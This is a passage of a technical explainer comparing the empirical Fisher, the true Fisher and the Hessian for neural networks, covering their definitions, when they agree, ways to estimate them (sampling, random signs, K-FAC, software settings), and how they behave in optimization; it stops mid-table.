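"Observed information" is yet another matrix. In statistics it means the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood at the observed data. Averaged over the training examples, it is the Hessian of the loss, H. The terms fit together as follows:

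| Source of the targets | Average outer product of the scores | Average negative second derivative of log p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | F | F |
| Data | EF | H |

The entries in the top row are equal, but those in the bottom row generally differ. F is the expected Hessian under the model, and H is the expected Hessian under the data. Martens warns against assuming that EF is the expected Hessian under the data. All three matrices differ in the two-weight ReLU network, where every entry of F is 1, every entry of EF is 9, and H has 1 on the diagonal and −2 off it.

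Statisticians have long kept the matrices in the bottom row apart. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), for example, defines an average Hessian Jₙ and an average outer product of gradients Iₙ, both at the observed data, and uses them together. (Its Jₙ is not a Jacobian.)

These are the main names in use:

| Inputs | Targets | Name used here | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
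| True distribution | Model | None | "Fisher" in statistics; "true FIM" in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics* |
| Training set | Model, exact expectation | True Fisher | "Empirical Fisher" in statistics; type-I or type-II Fisher |
| Training set | Model, random draws | Sampled Fisher | "Monte Carlo-approximated type-I Fisher" in Dangel and colleagues |
| Training set | Observed, outer products | Empirical Fisher | "Observed empirical FIM"; sometimes just "Fisher" |
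| Training set | Observed, second derivatives | Hessian | "Observed information" in statistics, usually as a sum |

Martens adds that people often mistakenly call EF the Gauss-Newton matrix as well. Such mislabelling can lead programmers to implement a different algorithm. Kunstner and colleagues report that other programmers have reimplemented two well-known methods designed for the true Fisher, one for training and one for continual learning, with EF in its place. They suggest that "empirical Fisher" may be a "fateful historical misnomer" and that a better name would be the non-central second moment of the gradient. The reliable way to identify EF in code is to check where the targets come from. If the program computes its gradients from the labels in the data set and never samples from the model or averages over its predictions, the outer products of those gradients give EF, whatever the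 variable is called.

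## When do the empirical and the true Fisher agree?

At a single input, the empirical Fisher has the same expected value as the true Fisher if the network predicts the true distribution of the targets. Kunstner and colleagues extend this to a whole data set. Suppose that

- the training pairs are independent draws from one distribution;
- the model is well-specified, so some parameter setting θ₀ reproduces the true conditional distribution of the targets;
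- the network's parameters are at θ₀.

When the observed targets have the same distribution as targets drawn from the model at θ₀, EF(θ₀) is a sampled Fisher, so EF(θ₀) − F(θ₀) tends to zero as N grows, by the law of large numbers.

Training never reaches θ₀ exactly. But if the fitted model's predictions converge to the true distribution as N grows, then at the fitted parameters EF and F converge to each other, and both approach the Hessian.

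The theorem keeps the number of weights P fixed while N grows, and linear regression shows why that matters. Let the noise have variance 1, as the loss assumes. A least-squares fit also fits some of the noise, so the mean squared residual on the training data is 1 − P/N on average. With 1,000 examples, it is 0.99 for 10 weights, 0.5 for 500 and zero for 1,000. With 1,000 weights, EF is therefore zero even though the model is well-specified, while F is not zero because it does not depend on the residuals.

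### White's information matrix equality

Econometricians studied the same question before neural networks became common. White (1982, *Econometrica*), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, θ*, when the true distribution lies outside the model. Geyer (2003), in the university lecture notes *5601 Notes*, characterizes θ* as the parameter that maximizes the expected log-likelihood under the true distribution.

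At θ*, the limit of EF is the expected outer product of the score, and the limit of H is the expected negative second derivative of the log-likelihood. If the model is well-specified, these limits are equal, a result called the information matrix equality. The proof is the one given earlier for the two forms of the Fisher, with the true distribution in place of the model's. If the model is misspecified, the equality generally fails, as Shalizi notes in a review of White's later book.

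White's equality relates EF to H, while the theorem above relates EF to F. For linear and logistic regression, H equals F at every θ, so the two statements are equivalent. In a deeper network, H also contains the residual term, but at θ₀ the residuals have mean zero at every input, so the term is zero in expectation. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends White's results to models of y given x that don't specify the distribution of x, as is the case for a neural network.

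When the equality fails, the usual formula for the uncertainty of the estimate fails with it. Geyer's derivation starts from the fact that the gradient of the average loss is zero at the estimate θ̂. Expanding that gradient around θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹∇L(θ*).

The gradient on the right is an average of N independent terms with mean zero, so its covariance is approximately EF/N. Hence

Cov(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ EF H⁻¹.

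This is the sandwich covariance, so called because EF sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If EF = H = F, it reduces to the textbook formula F⁻¹/N.

Take the model f = θx with a loss that assumes noise of variance 1, and let half of 100 inputs be 1 and the other half 2. F and H are both 2.5. Suppose that the noise really has variance 0.2 at x = 1 and 1.8 at x = 2, which averages to the assumed value. At the true slope, the expected EF is (0.2 + 4 × 1.8)/2 = 3.7. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.063 for the slope, and the sandwich gives 0.077, which is correct. EF is useful here because it differs from F: it measures how much the gradient would vary from one data set to another. (For a large network the formula needs modification, because H usually has no inverse and many settings of the weights fit equally well.)

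White also turned the equality into a test of the model. *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes it as comparing some or all elements of the expected Hessian with those of the variance of the score. A clear difference is evidence of misspecification, but agreement does not prove that the model is right. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models* (2012) repeats White's example of fitting a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation to data that may not be normal. Working out the two matrices shows that they agree whenever the data have no skew and a fourth central moment of three times the squared variance. A variable that equals −√3, 0 or √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 meets both conditions but is not normal.

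Squared error with a fixed variance requires even less, only that the noise have the right mean and variance at each input. If every target is the true mean plus or minus 1, every squared residual at the true weights is 1, so EF equals F in any data set.

### Accuracy does not imply agreement

People often say that the two matrices agree when the model is "a good fit for the data". Kunstner and colleagues tested this claim with three logistic regressions on 1,000 points each. Every point had two features, drawn from one Gaussian for class 0 and another for class 1:

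| Data | Class 0 | Class 1 | Accuracy | EF and F at the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-specified | Mean (1, 1), covariance 2I | Mean (−1, −1), covariance 2I | 73% | Close |
| Misspecified, A | Mean (1.5, 1.5), covariance 3I | Mean (−1.5, −1.5), covariance I | At least 85% | Different |
| Misspecified, B | Mean (−1, −1), variances 1.5, covariance −0.9 | Mean (1, 1), variances 1.5, covariance 0.9 | At least 85% | Different |

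Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are linear in the features. For two Gaussian classes this is true only if the classes have the same covariance matrix. Otherwise the true log-odds contain quadratic terms, and the model's probabilities are wrong at most inputs even after the best fit.

The less accurate model is the one whose matrices agree. Its classes overlap heavily, which limits accuracy, but its predicted probabilities are right. In the other two data sets the classes are easier to separate, and a straight boundary separates them well despite the wrong probabilities. (The published settings may contain a slip. With covariance 2I the best possible accuracy is 84%, not 73%. If 2 is the standard deviation, it is 76%.)

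Kunstner and colleagues also give regression examples in which x is standard normal and the model is a straight line. If y = x + ε and the noise has variance 2 instead of the assumed 1, EF at the best fit is about twice F, so a constant factor would correct it. If the data instead follow y = x + ½x² + ε with noise of variance 1, no constant factor can correct EF. F is the identity matrix for a line with an intercept and a slope. The residual at the best fit is ½(x² − 1) + ε, and averaging its square times the squared derivatives gives EF entries of 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope. The slope entry is larger because the missing curve produces its largest errors at extreme values of x, where the slope has the most influence on the prediction.

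### When the network fits its training data exactly

A large network can represent almost any conditional distribution, which helps it to be well-specified. But this flexibility also lets it fit every training target, including the noise, unless there is a great deal of data. Kunstner and colleagues therefore doubt that deep networks often meet both conditions.

For squared error, an exact fit gives the lowest possible training loss and makes EF the zero matrix, but F is still nonzero, as in the earlier example of a line through both data points.

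With cross-entropy, both matrices shrink as the fit improves, EF faster than F. If a two-class network with one log-odds output gives the labelled class a probability of 1 − ε, the factor that multiplies the outer product of the Jacobian is ε² in EF and ε(1 − ε) in F:

| ε | EF | F | F divided by EF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
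| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

If ε is the same for every example, EF is F divided by a constant. In practice ε varies, and EF gives examples with larger ε more relative weight than F does. An example with ε = 0.1 counts about 9 times as much in F as one with ε = 0.01, but 100 times as much in EF.

The factor of 99 arises because the training set contains no mistakes. If the network were right to be 99% sure, one label in a hundred would contradict it. Each of these would contribute 0.99² to EF, and the average would be

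0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099,

which is the value for F. The rare mistakes account for 99% of that average, and a network that has memorized its training labels makes none of them.

If the same network is 99% sure of every prediction but wrong on 5% of new examples, the average factor in EF is 0.049, about five times the one in F. With equal Jacobians and the same weights, EF would be 99 times smaller than F on the training set but about five times larger on a test set. A measured ratio of the two matrices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data it was computed on.

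### Uniform predictions

EF and F can agree without a good fit, as the first row of the table shows. If a two-class network gives both classes a probability of ½, the score with respect to the log-odds is ½ or −½, depending on the label. Its square is ¼ for either label, which equals π(1 − π). EF and F therefore agree exactly on every example, even if the labels are random or all wrong.

Kunstner and colleagues point out that their optimization experiments with logistic regression started from this point, because zero weights give uniform predictions, and that this favoured EF. They add that the matrices also coincide when the predicted probability is 0 or 1, but this is true only if the prediction is correct. For a fully confident mistake, the squared score tends to 1 and the Fisher factor to 0. The agreement at uniform predictions ends as soon as the predictions move. At π = 0.6 the factor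 in F is 0.24, while the factor in EF is 0.16 if the more likely class is correct and 0.36 if it is not.

With three or more classes, the middle matrices cannot be equal for a single example, because F_R has rank C − 1 and the matrix in EF has rank 1. For uniform predictions over three classes, the eigenvalues of F_R are 1/3, 1/3 and 0, while those of the EF matrix are 2/3, 0 and 0. Both traces are 2/3, so comparing only the traces would miss the difference.

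Agreement on average over the labels is still possible, but it requires correct probabilities. Let q be the true class probabilities at an input. Setting the off-diagonal entries of the expected EF matrix equal to those of F_R gives

qᵢ/πᵢ + qⱼ/πⱼ = 2

for every pair of classes. With three or more classes, the only solution is q = π. With two classes, there is just one equation of this kind, and together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 it leaves two possibilities: q = π, or uniform predictions with any q at all.

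### Measurements in small networks

An early comparison in trained networks came from Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*. They first prove a bound on the gap. Let ‖·‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Then

‖F − EF‖² ≤ β χ²,

where β is the expected fourth power of the length of the score under the model, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the data and the model. For a classifier it is the average over inputs of Σᵢ(qᵢ − πᵢ)²/πᵢ. The proof writes the gap as an average of outer products weighted by q − π and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

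Dividing by πᵢ makes χ² very sensitive to rare, confident mistakes. When q is a single observed label y, the sum equals (1 − π_y)/π_y, which is 0.01 for π_y = 0.99 and 999 for π_y = 0.001. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 10,000 examples, and then one of those probabilities falls to 0.001. The average loss rises by about 7%, but the average χ² becomes eleven times as large. Thomas and colleagues therefore warn that a falling loss does not guarantee that the matrices are converging.

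For the measurements, they trained logistic regressions, networks with one or two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks on three standard image data sets. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of examples (5,000 to 50,000). Each run lasted 750,000 steps. They reduced the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly.

On the training data, F and EF eventually coincided for some models, but others still had a large gap at a low training loss. Thomas and colleagues also compared the matrices' scale, using the ratio of their traces, and their alignment, using the cosine of the angle between the matrices flattened into vectors. F and the Hessian H soon had nearly the same scale, and EF was larger than both. H was poorly aligned with F and EF at first, but all three quickly became closely aligned, so EF was roughly a scalar multiple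 of F in these networks.

A high cosine can hide large relative differences in the small entries, because the largest entries dominate it. The diagonal matrices diag(1, 0.01) and diag(1, 0.0001) have a cosine above 0.9999, yet the second entries of their inverses are 100 and 10,000. This difference might not affect a method that only ranks the most important weights, but it might affect one that inverts the matrix. The networks were also tiny by current standards, so the result shouldn't be treated as a general rule for large models.

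Thomas and colleagues also used the difference between the matrices to predict the generalization gap, the amount by which test loss exceeds training loss. Takeuchi's information criterion from 1976 estimates this gap as tr(H⁻¹EF)/N, with both matrices computed on the true data distribution. If the model is well-specified, EF = H, the trace is the number of weights, and the criterion becomes P/N, which is Akaike's version. When they computed the matrices on test data and left out the near-zero eigenvalues of H, Takeuchi's criterion tracked the gap closely across their networks, and much better than the trace of H alone. Replacing H with F made the estimate almost no worse, but replacing EF with F would have reduced the criterion to little more than a count of directions.

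### What a larger sample can show

More recently, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, compared EF with a matrix they call the true Fisher. They taught a small convolutional network to classify emotions from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, training on one person's data after another. To limit forgetting, they tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights with large Fisher values. As they computed EF from more samples, its cosine similarity to that matrix rose and its relative error fell. They concluded that EF needs at least about 500 samples to approximate the true Fisher.

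The paper describes the true Fisher as intractable and does not say how the reference matrix was obtained. As the sample grows, EF always converges to its own expected value under the data. If the reference matrix were EF on the full data set, the curves would therefore look the same even for a badly misspecified model.

In the earlier example, the coin is fair but the model gives heads a probability of 0.8. After 500 tosses, EF is typically within about 4% of its limit of 0.34, which is still more than twice the true Fisher of 0.16. Thomas and colleagues give a similar example with squared error, estimating the mean of a set of vectors. There, F is the identity, while EF at the best fit is the covariance matrix of the data, however much data there is.

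A larger sample therefore reduces the random error in EF but not its bias. To separate the two, one can compare EF at increasing sample sizes with a reference that uses the same inputs but takes its targets from the model. Random error alone would make the difference shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. If the difference stops shrinking at some level, the remainder is bias.

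Peire and colleagues themselves argue that EEG data are unlikely to meet the conditions for agreement, because the signals are noisy and vary over time and between people. The 500 samples are also not fully independent, because they cut the recordings into overlapping three-second windows. The result is a useful estimate of how many windows it takes to stabilize EF on these data, but it is weak evidence that EF had become close to the true Fisher.

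### When the observed outputs come from the model

Misspecification is not a problem if the model itself generates the targets. This happens in on-policy reinforcement learning, where a policy network assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in a state s and learns from actions it has just taken. The states serve as inputs and the actions as targets. Since the actions are sampled from the current output distribution, the average outer product of their scores is a sampled Fisher for the visited states. It is an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for those states from the first step of training, however poor the policy is.

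*Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (Huo, Dash and colleagues, 2026) uses this matrix and calls it the empirical Fisher. It cites the usual criticism that the empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the true one. That criticism does not apply to the expected value of the paper's matrix when actions are sampled from the current policy, though a single estimate can still be very noisy. The method uses one state and one action per update, so the estimate has rank 1 before a multiple of the identity is added.

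The outer product must contain only the score. The gradient for an action is its score multiplied by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Taking the outer product of this gradient with itself would multiply each score's outer product by the squared advantage, so an action with an advantage of 3 would count nine times and one with an advantage of 0 would not count at all. Huo and colleagues use the advantage only in the gradient, not in the matrix.

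The actions must also come from the current policy. If a policy chose between two actions with equal probability and later updates raised the probability of one to 0.8, the old actions are like tosses of the fair coin, and their mean squared score is 0.34 instead of 0.16. Weighting each old action by its new probability divided by its old one (1.6 or 0.4 here) restores the expected value of 0.16.

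The same caution applies to a language model that learns from its own responses. Many programs sample text at a temperature below 1, multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. If the model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.8 and the program doubles the logits, it samples that token with a probability of about 0.94. The mean squared score with respect to the model's original log-odds is then 0.075, less than half the true value of 0.16.

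## How is the true Fisher computed or estimated?

The true Fisher averages over all the outputs that the model could produce for each training input. For one input the result is JᵀF_R J, so a program only needs vectors that reproduce F_R. Backpropagation turns any vector u at the network's outputs into Jᵀu, which has one entry per weight. If u is random and E[uuᵀ] = F_R, then

E[(Jᵀu)(Jᵀu)ᵀ] = Jᵀ E[uuᵀ] J = JᵀF_R J.

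Most methods for computing F differ only in their choice of u.

### Exact computation

Dangel and colleagues factor F_R as SSᵀ and backpropagate the columns of S one at a time. For squared error S is the identity matrix, so there is one backward pass per output. For cross-entropy,

S = diag(√π) − π√πᵀ,

where the square root applies to each entry of π. Column c equals √π_c (e_c − π), which is the gradient for class c times the square root of its probability. Adding up the outer products therefore weights each class by its probability, as the definition of the true Fisher requires. This takes C backward passes for each input.

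Sun needed 819,200 backward passes to compute the exact Fisher diagonal of an image network with 100 classes on 8,192 inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need about 262 million for the same number of positions. The whole matrix takes even more computation. *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (Soen and Sun, 2021) gives the number of operations for one input as on the order of m²P + mP². A program must repeat the computation whenever the weights change.

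When the network has a single output, F_R is one number, and a single backward pass with u = √F_R gives the exact contribution of an input to the true Fisher. For a two-class network that outputs the log-odds, u is √(π(1 − π)). In single-output regression and two-class classification, the true Fisher therefore takes about as much computation as the empirical one and requires no sampling.

### Multiplying by the Fisher without building it

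Many algorithms never use F itself, only its product with some vector v. A program can compute Fv exactly in three steps:

1. A forward-mode pass computes δ = Jv, the first-order change in the outputs when the weights move along v.
2. The program multiplies δ by F_R. For squared error this leaves δ unchanged, and for cross-entropy it gives the entries πᵢ(δᵢ − Σⱼπⱼδⱼ).
3. A backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

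In the three-class example with π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), suppose v raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The mean of δ under π is 0.5, so the second step gives (0.35, −0.3, −0.05), and the backward pass starts from this vector.

A Fisher-vector product takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute a gradient, and the number of passes does not depend on the number of classes. These products are enough to solve Fd = −∇L with the conjugate gradient method, which needs one per iteration.

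Products Fv are less convenient for finding individual entries of F. Computing the full matrix takes P products, one for each weight. To estimate only the diagonal, one can fill v with random signs and multiply v by Fv entry by entry. The result is correct on average, but the off-diagonal entries of F add noise. For example, if F is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, its diagonal is (1, 1), but v = (1, 1) gives the estimate (2, 2) and v = (1, −1) gives (0, 0).

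### Sampling one output per input

To compute the sampled Fisher, a program draws a target ỹ for each input from the network's output distribution and backpropagates the loss with ỹ as the label. With M draws per input, it averages the outer products of the M gradients.

For squared error with σ² = 1, the sampled target is ỹ = f + ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The gradient at the outputs is f − ỹ = −ε, so the program can backpropagate random noise. It must treat ỹ as a constant, because if it also differentiates through ỹ, f cancels out and every gradient is zero.

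Dangel and colleagues note that M is usually 1 in practice. The sampled Fisher then takes about as much computation as the empirical Fisher, which also needs one backward pass per input. However, the empirical Fisher can reuse the pass that training already performs, while the sampled Fisher needs a separate one.

Sampling the labels adds noise to the estimate. For squared error with one output, the sampled Fisher multiplies the outer product of the Jacobian by ε² instead of 1, where ε is a standard normal draw. The mean of ε² is 1 and its variance is E[ε⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 1.41 times the correct value. Averaging over 200 inputs with equal Jacobians reduces this to 10% of the correct value.

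The sampled estimate is much noisier for a confident classifier. If a two-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the squared score with respect to the log-odds is 0.0001 in 99% of draws and 0.9801 in the other 1%. Its mean is the true value, 0.0099, but its standard deviation is 0.0975, nearly ten times the mean, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 9,700 such inputs. With only 100 inputs, there is a 37% chance that no draw picks the unlikely class, in which case the estimate is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value.

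Soen and Sun (2021) point out that the noise disappears at a probability of 0.5, because the squared score is then the same for both classes.

### Using the most likely output

Replacing the random draw with the model's most likely output removes the noise, but for squared error it also makes the matrix zero. The most likely target is f itself, so every gradient is zero.

For a classifier, the shortcut gives a nonzero but biased result. In the three-class example, using only the most likely class gives a middle matrix with a trace of 0.14, while the trace of F_R is 0.46. In general, the trace of F_R exceeds that of the shortcut by 2(π_max − Σπᵢ²), where π_max is the largest probability. This difference is never negative and is zero only for uniform predictions. In the two-class network above, the shortcut always returns 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. More data does not remove the bias, because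 the missing part comes from outputs that the shortcut leaves out.

This matrix uses the network's most likely class instead of the label, so it is not the empirical Fisher. The two are equal on any data set where the most likely class is always the labelled one, such as a training set the network has memorized.

### More outputs or more inputs

If a program estimates the Fisher from a random subset of the inputs, the choice of inputs adds noise of its own. In their 2024 paper, Soen and Sun separate the two sources. With K randomly chosen inputs and M sampled outputs for each, the variance of a diagonal entry is

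(1/K) [ V_in + V_out/M ],

where V_in is the variance of the exact Fisher from one input to another and V_out is the average variance from drawing a single output.

For f = θx with squared error, where x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the exact Fisher for one input is x². This is 1 or 4, so its variance across inputs is V_in = 2.25. The variance from one draw is 2x⁴, which is 2 or 32 and averages to V_out = 17. The total variance for one input and one draw is therefore 19.25. Ten draws for the same input reduce it to 3.95, while ten inputs with one draw each reduce it to 1.93.

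For a fixed number of backward passes, new inputs always do at least as well as extra draws, because they reduce both terms. Extra draws make more sense once a program has used all the training inputs, or if forward passes take a lot of compute.

### Sampling second derivatives instead

The true Fisher also equals the expected negative second derivative of the log-likelihood, which gives another estimator. The program still draws targets from the model, but it averages Hessians of the loss instead of outer products of gradients. Both of Soen and Sun's papers compare the two estimators. Both errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of draws, but the noise in the outer products grows with the first derivatives of the network's outputs, while the noise in the sampled Hessian grows with their second derivatives.

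For natural parameters, the sampled Hessian for one input is

JᵀF_R J − Σⱼ gⱼ(ỹ) ∇²fⱼ.

The first term is the exact Fisher. The second has mean zero and contains all the noise. In the last layer, the logits are linear in the weights, so ∇²fⱼ is zero and the estimate is exact.

The two-weight ReLU network from earlier, with x = 1 and both weights equal to 1, shows how the estimators behave. Every entry of its true Fisher is 1. If ε is the noise in the sampled target, the estimates are

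| | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer product | ε² | ε² | 2ε² and 0 |
| Sampled Hessian | 1 | 1 − ε | 2 − ε and ε |

The sampled Hessian has no noise on the diagonal, but one of its eigenvalues is negative whenever ε is below 0 or above 2, which happens about 52% of the time. A single sampled Hessian can therefore be unsafe to use as a preconditioner. The outer product never has a negative eigenvalue.

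Soen and Sun rule out the sampled Hessian for ReLU networks because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. This is stricter than necessary, since the identity behind the estimator fails only if the input to some unit is exactly zero. Elsewhere, the second derivative of a plain feedforward ReLU network's outputs with respect to any single weight is zero, so the sampled Hessian gives the Fisher diagonal exactly.

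In the 2024 paper, Soen and Sun measured the variance of both estimators in a four-layer network with sigmoid units during training on handwritten digits. In the first three layers, the outer product had lower variance than the sampled Hessian. The outer product's variance was highest in the last layer, where the sampled Hessian had zero variance. They recommend choosing the estimator separately for each layer.

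They also ran natural gradient descent on small linear and logistic regressions, where the outer product made training unstable and the sampled Hessian did better. In these models every weight belongs to the last layer, so the sampled Hessian was exact for each input. The comparison therefore shows the harm from sampling noise more than the merit of a particular estimator. The practical obstacle is that the second derivatives of a deep network take a lot of computation, even for the diagonal alone.

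### One backward pass for a whole batch

Outer products require a separate gradient for each example, but an ordinary backward pass on a batch returns only the mean or the sum of the gradients. Let s₁, …, s_b be the scores of the b examples in a batch, and s̄ their mean. Then

b s̄s̄ᵀ = (1/b) Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + (1/b) Σ sᵢsⱼᵀ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. As explained earlier, these cross terms vanish in expectation if the program draws the targets from the model. Squaring the mean gradient and multiplying by b is then an unbiased estimate of the batch's true Fisher. One version of Sophia, an optimizer for language models introduced in 2023, estimates the Fisher diagonal this way.

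Sun proposes a different estimate that also takes one backward pass per batch. It uses every class instead of drawing one. The program computes

h = Σₙ Σ_y ξₙ_y √πₙ_y log p(y | xₙ, θ),

where each ξₙ_y is an independent random sign, 1 or −1, and the factors √πₙ_y count as constants. The gradient of h is the sum of all the classes' scores, each times √π and a random sign. In the outer product of this gradient with itself, terms for different classes or inputs cancel on average because their signs are independent. The terms that remain are π s sᵀ, so dividing by the number of inputs gives an unbiased estimate of F.

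This estimator adapts Hutchinson's method for estimating the trace of a matrix. It backpropagates u = Sξ from the outputs, a random combination of the C columns that the exact method backpropagates one at a time. Sun proves that the standard deviation of each estimated diagonal entry is at most √2 times the entry's true value, for any network and any predictions.

The sampled Fisher has no such limit. With confident predictions, the relative noise from a single draw grows without limit as the probability of the more likely class approaches 1. This is a better example than Sun's, which is the two-class model f = θx near θ = 0 with inputs that occasionally take extreme values. All the noise in Sun's example comes from sampling the inputs. Since the predictions are uniform, drawing one label for every training input would give the exact Fisher.

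The next table gives the standard deviation of the estimate of one diagonal entry from one batch, as a multiple of the true value. The network has two classes and gives one of them a probability of 0.99 at every input, and all the Jacobians are equal.

| Batch size | Sampled outputs, separate gradients | Sampled outputs, squared mean gradient | Random signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.85 | 9.85 | 0.20 |
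| 64 | 1.23 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

For a single input, random signs are almost fifty times as accurate as a sampled output. For large batches, the two one-pass methods are about equally noisy, because each squares a single random total. Their error falls only when the program averages over more batches. Estimates from separate gradients keep getting more accurate as the batch grows, but they take more time or memory.

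Sun tested the random signs on six classification tasks with text, images and speech, averaging over 128 batches of 64 inputs. If all the batches contributed equally, the bound would imply an average relative error of about 0.10. The measured errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. The empirical Fisher was computed at nearly the same speed, but its errors ranged from 0.17 to 56.8. The largest of these may be a poor guide to the errors on the most important weights, because an average of relative errors counts weights with a tiny Fisher value as much as any others.

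It is also unclear what the empirical column measures. Sun defines the empirical Fisher with a separate outer product for each example but allows each method only one backward pass per batch. An ordinary pass returns only the summed gradient, so these figures may describe its square instead. Sun leaves out the sampled Fisher because it needs a backward pass for every example, but also omits the squared mean gradient with sampled outputs, which doesn't.

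The random estimate of Sun's lower bound, which keeps one eigenvector of F_R per input, did better than the full set of random signs on two fine-tuned language networks. On a two-class task, their errors were 0.05 and 0.18, respectively. With two classes, the bound equals F, so the remaining error comes from the random signs.

### Squaring the batch gradient with observed targets

Many programs square the mean gradient of a batch without sampling any outputs, so the cross terms remain. If the batch consists of b independent draws from the training set, each of the b matching pairs contributes EF on average, and each of the b(b − 1) other pairs contributes ∇L∇Lᵀ. Dividing by b² gives

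E[s̄s̄ᵀ] = EF/b + (1 − 1/b) ∇L∇Lᵀ.

The result mixes the empirical Fisher with the square of the full gradient, and the proportions depend on the batch size. In the earlier example with two data points, EF is 50.5 at θ = 0 and 1.44 at the best fit, θ = 2.2. The squared full gradient is 5.5² = 30.25 at θ = 0 and zero at the best fit. The expected values are

| Batch size | θ = 0, squared mean | θ = 0, multiplied by b | θ = 2.2, squared mean | θ = 2.2, multiplied by b |
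| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 40.4 | 80.8 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 30.9 | 988 | 0.045 | 1.44 |

If the targets were drawn from the model, every entry in the columns "multiplied by b" would be 2.5, the true Fisher. With observed targets, multiplying by b gives the empirical Fisher at the minimum, but far from the minimum it makes the error much larger. Without the multiplication, the matrix at the minimum is smaller by a factor of b, the batch size. In continual learning, this can make the penalty on changing old weights much weaker than intended.

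### How K-FAC uses sampled outputs

These estimates all describe a P × P matrix, which is too large to store or invert for most networks. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which replaces each layer's block of F with a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices.

Suppose that a layer computes z = Wa from its input a, and let g_z be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to z. The gradient with respect to W is g_z aᵀ, and the layer's block of F is exactly the average of

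(aaᵀ) ⊗ (g_z g_zᵀ).

The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and g_z g_zᵀ separately to get A and B, then approximates the block by A ⊗ B. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has 10¹² entries, while A and B have a million each. The inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so a program only has to invert the two small matrices.

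Targets affect only B. To estimate B for the true Fisher, a program samples outputs from the model, usually one per input, and collects g_z at every layer during a single backward pass. If it reuses the training gradients, A stays the same and B becomes the factor for the empirical Fisher. Martens and Grosse report that K-FAC's updates take only several times as much computation as the plain stochastic gradient. The memory and computation needed to store and invert the factors do not depend on how much data went into them, so a program can average them over many batches to reduce the sampling noise.

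Dangel and colleagues test their code on networks without activation functions, trained with squared error. In such a network, the Jacobian from z to the outputs is the same for every input, so the expected value of g_z g_zᵀ under the model is also the same for every input, and averaging the factors separately introduces no error. Any remaining difference from the exact block comes from sampling. With observed targets, the factorization is generally inexact even for these networks, because the size of the residual can depend on the input.

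### Choosing the matrix in software

In Dangel and colleagues' code, one setting determines the matrix by changing the backpropagated vectors:

| Setting | Vectors for each input | Matrix that K-FAC approximates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "type-2" | All columns of S | True Fisher |
| "mc=1" | One gradient at a sampled target | Sampled Fisher |
| "empirical" | The training gradient | Empirical Fisher |

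The function that multiplies by the sampled Fisher also takes the training labels as an argument, but it uses only their shape, to work out the scale of the loss. So a function that takes labels doesn't necessarily compute the empirical Fisher.

The Python library curvlinops represents each matrix as an object that multiplies vectors. Its tutorial *Monte-Carlo approximation of the Fisher* compares two of these objects. GGNLinearOperator computes exact products with the GGN, which equals the true Fisher for squared error and cross-entropy. FisherMCLinearOperator estimates products with the Fisher from sampled targets, drawing one per input unless the user raises mc_samples.

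The tutorial's test case is a three-class network with 88 weights and ten random inputs. The Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices was 0.375 with one draw per input, 0.302 with two, 0.170 with four and 0.061 with eight. In theory, eight times as many draws should reduce the typical error by a factor of about 2.8, but here the error fell by a factor of 6. This is a single run, and the first draw was probably unlucky, since two other one-draw estimates with different seeds differed from each other by only 0.154.

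FisherMCLinearOperator has its own random seed and draws the same targets every time it multiplies a vector, so the matrix stays fixed while a method such as conjugate gradients multiplies by it repeatedly. Several such objects with the default seed, at the same weights and on the same data, all give the same estimate, so averaging them does not reduce the noise. Independent estimates require different seeds.

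## What happens when the empirical Fisher is used in optimization?

For the model f = θx with data points (1, 1) and (2, 5), the gradient of the average loss is 2.5(θ − 2.2) and the true Fisher is 2.5. A natural-gradient step with step size 1 therefore lands on the best fit, θ = 2.2, from any starting point. If EF replaces F, the results are

| Starting θ | Gradient | EF | Fisher step lands at | EF step lands at | Step size at which EF would land at 2.2 |
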